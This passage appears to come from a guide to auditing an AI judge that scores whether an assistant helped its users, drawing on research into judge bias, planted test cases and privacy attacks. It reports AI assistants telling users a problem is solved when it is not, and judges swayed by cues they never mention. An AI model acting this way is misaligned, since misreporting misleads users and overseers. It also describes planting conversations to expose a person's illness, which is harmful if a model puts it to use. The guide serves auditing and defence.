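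An auditor can change how the user writes to check whether style affects the score, since telling an assessor to ignore something doesn't always work. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) rewrote correct student answers in informal English, in non-native English, or with grammar mistakes, and told two models not to penalize any of this. Llama 3.3 70B still took an average of 1.90 points out of ten off informal essays and 1.35 off non-native ones. Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20 and 0.90. Scores for math and programming barely changed. The test used only 20 essay questions and models that are now old, and style is arguably part of what makes an essay good. But judging whether someone benefited from a conversation is more like grading an essay than checking a sum, unless the log records the result.

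**Swap the product's name.** Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added labels to answers and had seven models score them from one to ten. The effects on Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

| Text added to the same answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| A prefix crediting GPT-4 | About 0 |
| A prefix crediting GPT-2, a much older model | −0.38 |
| A claim that someone had carefully revised it | About +0.8 |
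| A claim that most reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |
| A negative label for its author, such as "extremist" | −0.94 |

Unfavorable cues lowered scores from all seven models, not only from Llama, which is small. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

Asking the assessor for its reasons probably won't expose such an effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose between pairs of stories. It picked the first story 78% of the time when that story was labelled human and the other AI, but 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never mentioned such labels when explaining their choices. The company should remove version names from logs before scoring them.

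An assistant may tell users that it has solved their problem when it hasn't, and an audit can test whether such claims raise the assessor's score. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how much such claims affect an AI judge. A note asserting a verdict had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for it, and "definitely" had more effect than "might." A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Claims placed among the AI agent's own messages had roughly half the effect of those in the judge's instructions, but they still affected its verdict. The company could make two copies of each log, adding "Your dispute is now resolved" to the assistant's last message in one and an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the other. The first copy shouldn't get a higher score.

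**Translating the log.** *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models' verdicts matched their English verdicts more closely in European languages than in Arabic or Telugu. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian to the same specifications, then had GPT-5-mini score them. They report almost no correlation (−0.06) between the Estonian and Hungarian rankings of the six models by coherence. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's average scores, which put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages.

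Their other test is more convincing. The judge had to infer the specification from each dialogue. Dialogues by GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.62 in Estonian and 0.34 in Finnish, while those by Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.36 and 0.62. But the dialogues weren't translations of one another, so the scores may reflect real differences in quality. The company can avoid that problem by having a person translate real logs and check that the facts haven't changed. Chung and Freienthal also recommend collecting about 100 expert labels in each language, which seems sensible.

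Translating the assessor's instructions as well is risky, because it can shift scores in different directions for different models. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested this with four models and 27 languages. For the same texts, translating the instructions raised Gemma 3's average scores by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Part of Gemma's rise may be a recovery from its unusually low scores under the plain English prompt.

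### Planting cases with known answers

An assessor that gives everyone a five will pass every paired test. To check whether scores are right, auditors need cases where they know what happened. Staff can create these cases by using the assistant through test accounts, with a colleague playing the electricity company.

| Planted session | Correct score |
|---|---|
| The user thanks the assistant warmly, though the supplier has already rejected the letter | 2 |
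| The user grumbles about slow replies, then confirms that the refund has arrived | 5 |
| The assistant announces that the refund is on its way, and nothing confirms it | Not enough evidence |
| The user is cheerful but mentions a late fee, because she stopped paying on the assistant's advice | 1 |
| The user takes the letter and leaves without a word | Not enough evidence |

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports a large test of this kind at Amazon. AI agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers, and software checked whether each agent had done what the customer wanted, mostly by inspecting the database. Three people read 150 of the conversations without knowing the results. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying for the customer (57.5%) and in 57.3% of all 150, so a satisfying rating gave no indication of whether the agent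 had succeeded.

An AI judge did better when it could see the task and the agent's actions. In the full set, 40.2% of conversations had failed, compared with 20.0% of those the judge accepted. But among the 150 conversations that people read, 48% of those the judge accepted had failed.

The team also weakened an agent by restricting how much it could write and how many steps it could take. Its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction ratings barely changed. Scores from the judge that could see the agent's actions reflected some of the decline, falling on average from 0.54 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. One conversation broke off mid-task and failed completely, yet it got the highest human rating of any weakened version.

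Failures in which the conversation breaks off are easy to plant but unusual. Among 1,485 failures by ordinary agents, 96.5% of the conversations ended normally. A simple check for whether the conversation had finished worked well on the crippled agents but would have caught only 3.5% of these failures. Most planted failures should therefore look finished. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate websites for simulated users, the simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed tasks to be done when the agent delivered them. This fell to 27% after a check of what had changed on the site.

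Planted cases should also be as hard as the company's decisions. The main judge in the Amazon study ranked 25 agents almost perfectly, mainly because some were far better than others. When two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Averaging four judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Skipping pairs whose score gap was within the noise roughly halved the error rate on the rest. The company's shortlist of variants will often contain pairs this close, so the final choice should depend on interviews.

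If the assessor scores all 50 planted cases of one kind correctly, its error rate on such cases is probably below 6%. This doesn't show how often it errs on real users, because the auditors chose how many cases of each kind to plant. They should leave planted cases out of the company's totals and hide them from the people who write the assessor's prompt, who could otherwise tune it to pass. They can also mix some into the human readers' cases to check that the readers are paying attention.

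### When to audit again

Changing the assessor's model is the clearest reason to repeat the audit. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study of a million scores, the choice of model explained 8.7% of the variation, compared with 1.2% for the choice of prompting strategy. How well a strategy worked also depended on the model, so a prompt that passed with one model needs to be retested with the next.

A new model family needs a further check. Bodhwani and colleagues compared scores from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The difference between them (Opus minus GPT-5.5) was 0.75 points out of seven higher for Claude agents than for others. They attribute this to Opus scoring its own family too high, but GPT-5.5 scoring Claude agents too low would explain it equally well. Either way, an agent could reach a minimum score with one judge and miss it with the other, even though the two judges ranked the agents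 in much the same order.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the expensive checks after a change rather than on fixed dates. This works for changes the company makes itself. But nobody announces a change in users, such as thousands of students joining in September. A small monthly sample would catch such a change.

The company can separate some of the causes by keeping 500 logs, with users' permission, and rescoring them every month. If their average score changes by more than about 0.1 points, the assessor has probably changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model. If their scores stay the same while scores for new logs rise, the cause is in the product or the users. To find out whether people are benefiting more or the assistant has learned to sound more successful, the company needs new human labels.

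### Keeping one outcome out of reach

The last part of the audit is to track an outcome that nobody uses to train the assistant or choose between variants. For the company, this could be the share of users who score a four or a five in 200 randomly chosen interviews each month. The company must use separate interviews to choose between shortlisted variants. Someone outside the product team should hold the results and have the authority to suspend the score.

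A comparison between two months of interviews has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to show much. For two half-years, with 1,200 interviews each, the margin is about 4 points. Suppose the assessor's total rises from 62% to 72% between two half-years, while the share of interviewed users who benefited rises from 60% to 61%. If the assessor's sensitivity were still 0.90 and its specificity still 0.80, the 10-point rise in its total would mean that the share of users who benefited had risen by about 14 points. Judging by the interviews, the real gain was at most about 5 points. The assessor has become more lenient, and the company should stop using its score until it has been recalibrated.

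A held-back outcome can also become unreliable if managers start choosing variants by the interview results, because those results then become a target. The company then needs another measure. People may stop cooperating too, like the developers in METR's second trial who refused to work without AI. The auditors should track how many people agree to be interviewed as closely as they track the answers.

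### Letting outsiders in

The company's own staff can do all of this, but they would be judging their employer's product. In a 2026 Anthropic pilot, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR designed their own studies of Claude users' conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

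Each group wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and the researchers received only the usual tallies and cluster descriptions. The data excluded business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and developers using Claude through its API. Anthropic could review the findings only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out information that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. It asked for some corrections to how the groups described its tool, but the groups were free to publish unflattering conclusions. Before handing over the results, Anthropic removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of each group's clusters, covering 3% to 4% of conversations, and told the researchers why. It has since published the data they received.

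The groups chose their questions and drew their conclusions independently. They were less independent in other ways, because Anthropic picked them from groups it already knew, paid for the runs, and supplied the model that read the conversations.

The main weakness was in checking Claude's answers. Anthropic's own researchers reword their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude conversations, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They could only practice on WildChat, and what worked there didn't always work on real traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude, but nobody could read the conversations to confirm this.

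The Stanford group found that people often have trouble getting what they want from Claude, but that working through this friction often leads to better results. This is plausible, and a useful warning to anyone whose assessor counts each correction as a failure. But Claude decided which conversations contained friction and whether the friction was productive, and the group couldn't read any of the conversations to check its judgments.

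Without seeing private logs, outsiders can run paired tests on public conversations, plant cases of their own, or check the assessor against known results, as METR did with Claude's time estimates. But they can't read a random sample of real cases, and only such a sample would show how often the assessor misreads actual users.

### Privacy tests and planted conversations

Anthropic also hired the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to require more users per cluster in future.

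The testers worked only from what Anthropic would publish. Anthropic separately judged it possible but impractical for someone to plant conversations, either to expose a person or to make a topic look more common than it is. It announces the sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from a very large number of conversations, form a big enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

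Large totals are hard to distort with planted conversations. If people held 100 million conversations during the period, an attacker would need to add about a million to raise a topic's share by one percentage point. Making a small topic appear is much easier. About 20,000 planted conversations would put about 50 in a sample of 250,000, which could be enough to form a cluster. The company should therefore trust its main totals more than evidence of a rare complaint.

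In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) challenge the privacy half of Anthropic's argument. They built their own copy of the tool and ran it on a mix of invented medical conversations and real ones from WildChat. An attacker who already knew a few facts about a person could plant conversations that made the tool's summaries reveal that person's illness. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack succeeded for 26% of targets when the dataset held 1,000 conversations and 2% when it held 100,000. Whenever the attack gave an answer, it was correct. The tool's automatic privacy check flagged none of the successful attacks.

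These tests left out random sampling from real traffic and Anthropic's human review, both of which would make an attack harder. But Annamalai and colleagues point out that giving outsiders access also creates attackers who know a study's design, or know someone who does. The Imperial test didn't cover such attackers. When the researchers reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it and described further protections it was exploring. The result also matters to anyone who uses such summaries as evidence, because the attackers could control some of the summaries' content.

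Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the output much, gave better protection in the same tests. However, it makes the results less useful, for example because they cover fewer topics.

### Who gets to read the logs

More privacy usually makes an assessor harder to check, but the company has choices between publishing logs and letting nobody read them.

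| Option | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and summaries only | Results that look odd | Nobody can confirm a misreading |
| Automatic records, such as whether code changed | Claims that contradict the record | Most benefits leave no such record |
| Survey answers linked to logs | Gaps between scores and what people report | People misjudge some benefits |
| Users check the assessor's verdict on their own session | Wrong outcomes and missing context | Polite or busy people may just agree |
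| Auditors read the logs of users who consent | Almost any misreading of the text | People who consent may be unusual |
| Auditors read a random sample in a secure room | The same, for everyone | Users may feel betrayed |

Anthropic already asks for consent of this kind in its interviews. For interviews since March 2026, the terms let Anthropic share people's responses, and data about their accounts and participation, with selected outside researchers or journalists, depending on what each person chooses in the session. The company could ask randomly chosen users of its assistant for similar consent and let them exclude any conversation. It should also remove details about other people, such as a relative whose debts the user described, because those people haven't consented.

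People who refuse to let auditors read their logs may be the ones the company most needs to hear from, since someone whose conversation went badly wrong, or was about an illness, has more reason to keep it private. The auditors can compare the assessor's scores for those who agree and those who refuse. If someone refuses, the auditors can also show them the assessor's verdict on their session and ask whether it is right, so that no stranger has to read the log.

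For most companies, the best default seems to be having outsiders read the logs of a few hundred consenting users. Keeping every log secret protects privacy, but it doesn't help the woman with the late fee if the assessor counts her as a success and nobody can notice the mistake.

### What to report and when to stop

Anyone who publishes a benefit score should be able to fill in this page:

| Item | What to report |
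|---|---|
| Claim | The benefit measured, for whom, over what period, and compared with what |
| Evidence | Logs, interviews or both, and who is missing from them |
| Assessor | Exact model, prompt, settings and dates |
| Missing scores | Share with "not enough evidence", for each version and group |
| Human labels | How the auditors drew the sample, how many cases they labeled, and how often readers agreed |
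| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals, for each version and large group |
| Totals | Raw and corrected, with intervals |
| Paired tests | Every change tried, the shift it caused, and the noise between identical runs |
| Planted cases | Number of each kind, and how many the assessor got right |
| Harm | Number of users who ended up worse off, and how many of them the assessor missed |
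| Held-back outcome | Its trend beside the score's trend, and who controls it |
| Use of the score | Whether anyone trains on it, chooses variants by it or earns a bonus from it |
| Access | Who outside the company could read cases, and what it withheld from them |
| Changes | What has changed since the last audit |

The company should stop using the score for decisions if the audit finds any of the following:

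- The assessor scores polite failures about as highly as real successes.
- An irrelevant change, such as removing thanks, shifts scores by as much as the difference the company wants to act on.
- For any version or large group, the assessor says yes about as often for people who didn't benefit as for people who did.
- It misses most of the users who ended up worse off.
- Scores for the fixed logs have moved by more than the noise between runs, and nobody has recalibrated since.
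- The score has risen, and the held-back outcome rules out a matching rise in benefit.
- Nobody independent of the product team has been able to compare a random sample of scores with what happened to the users.
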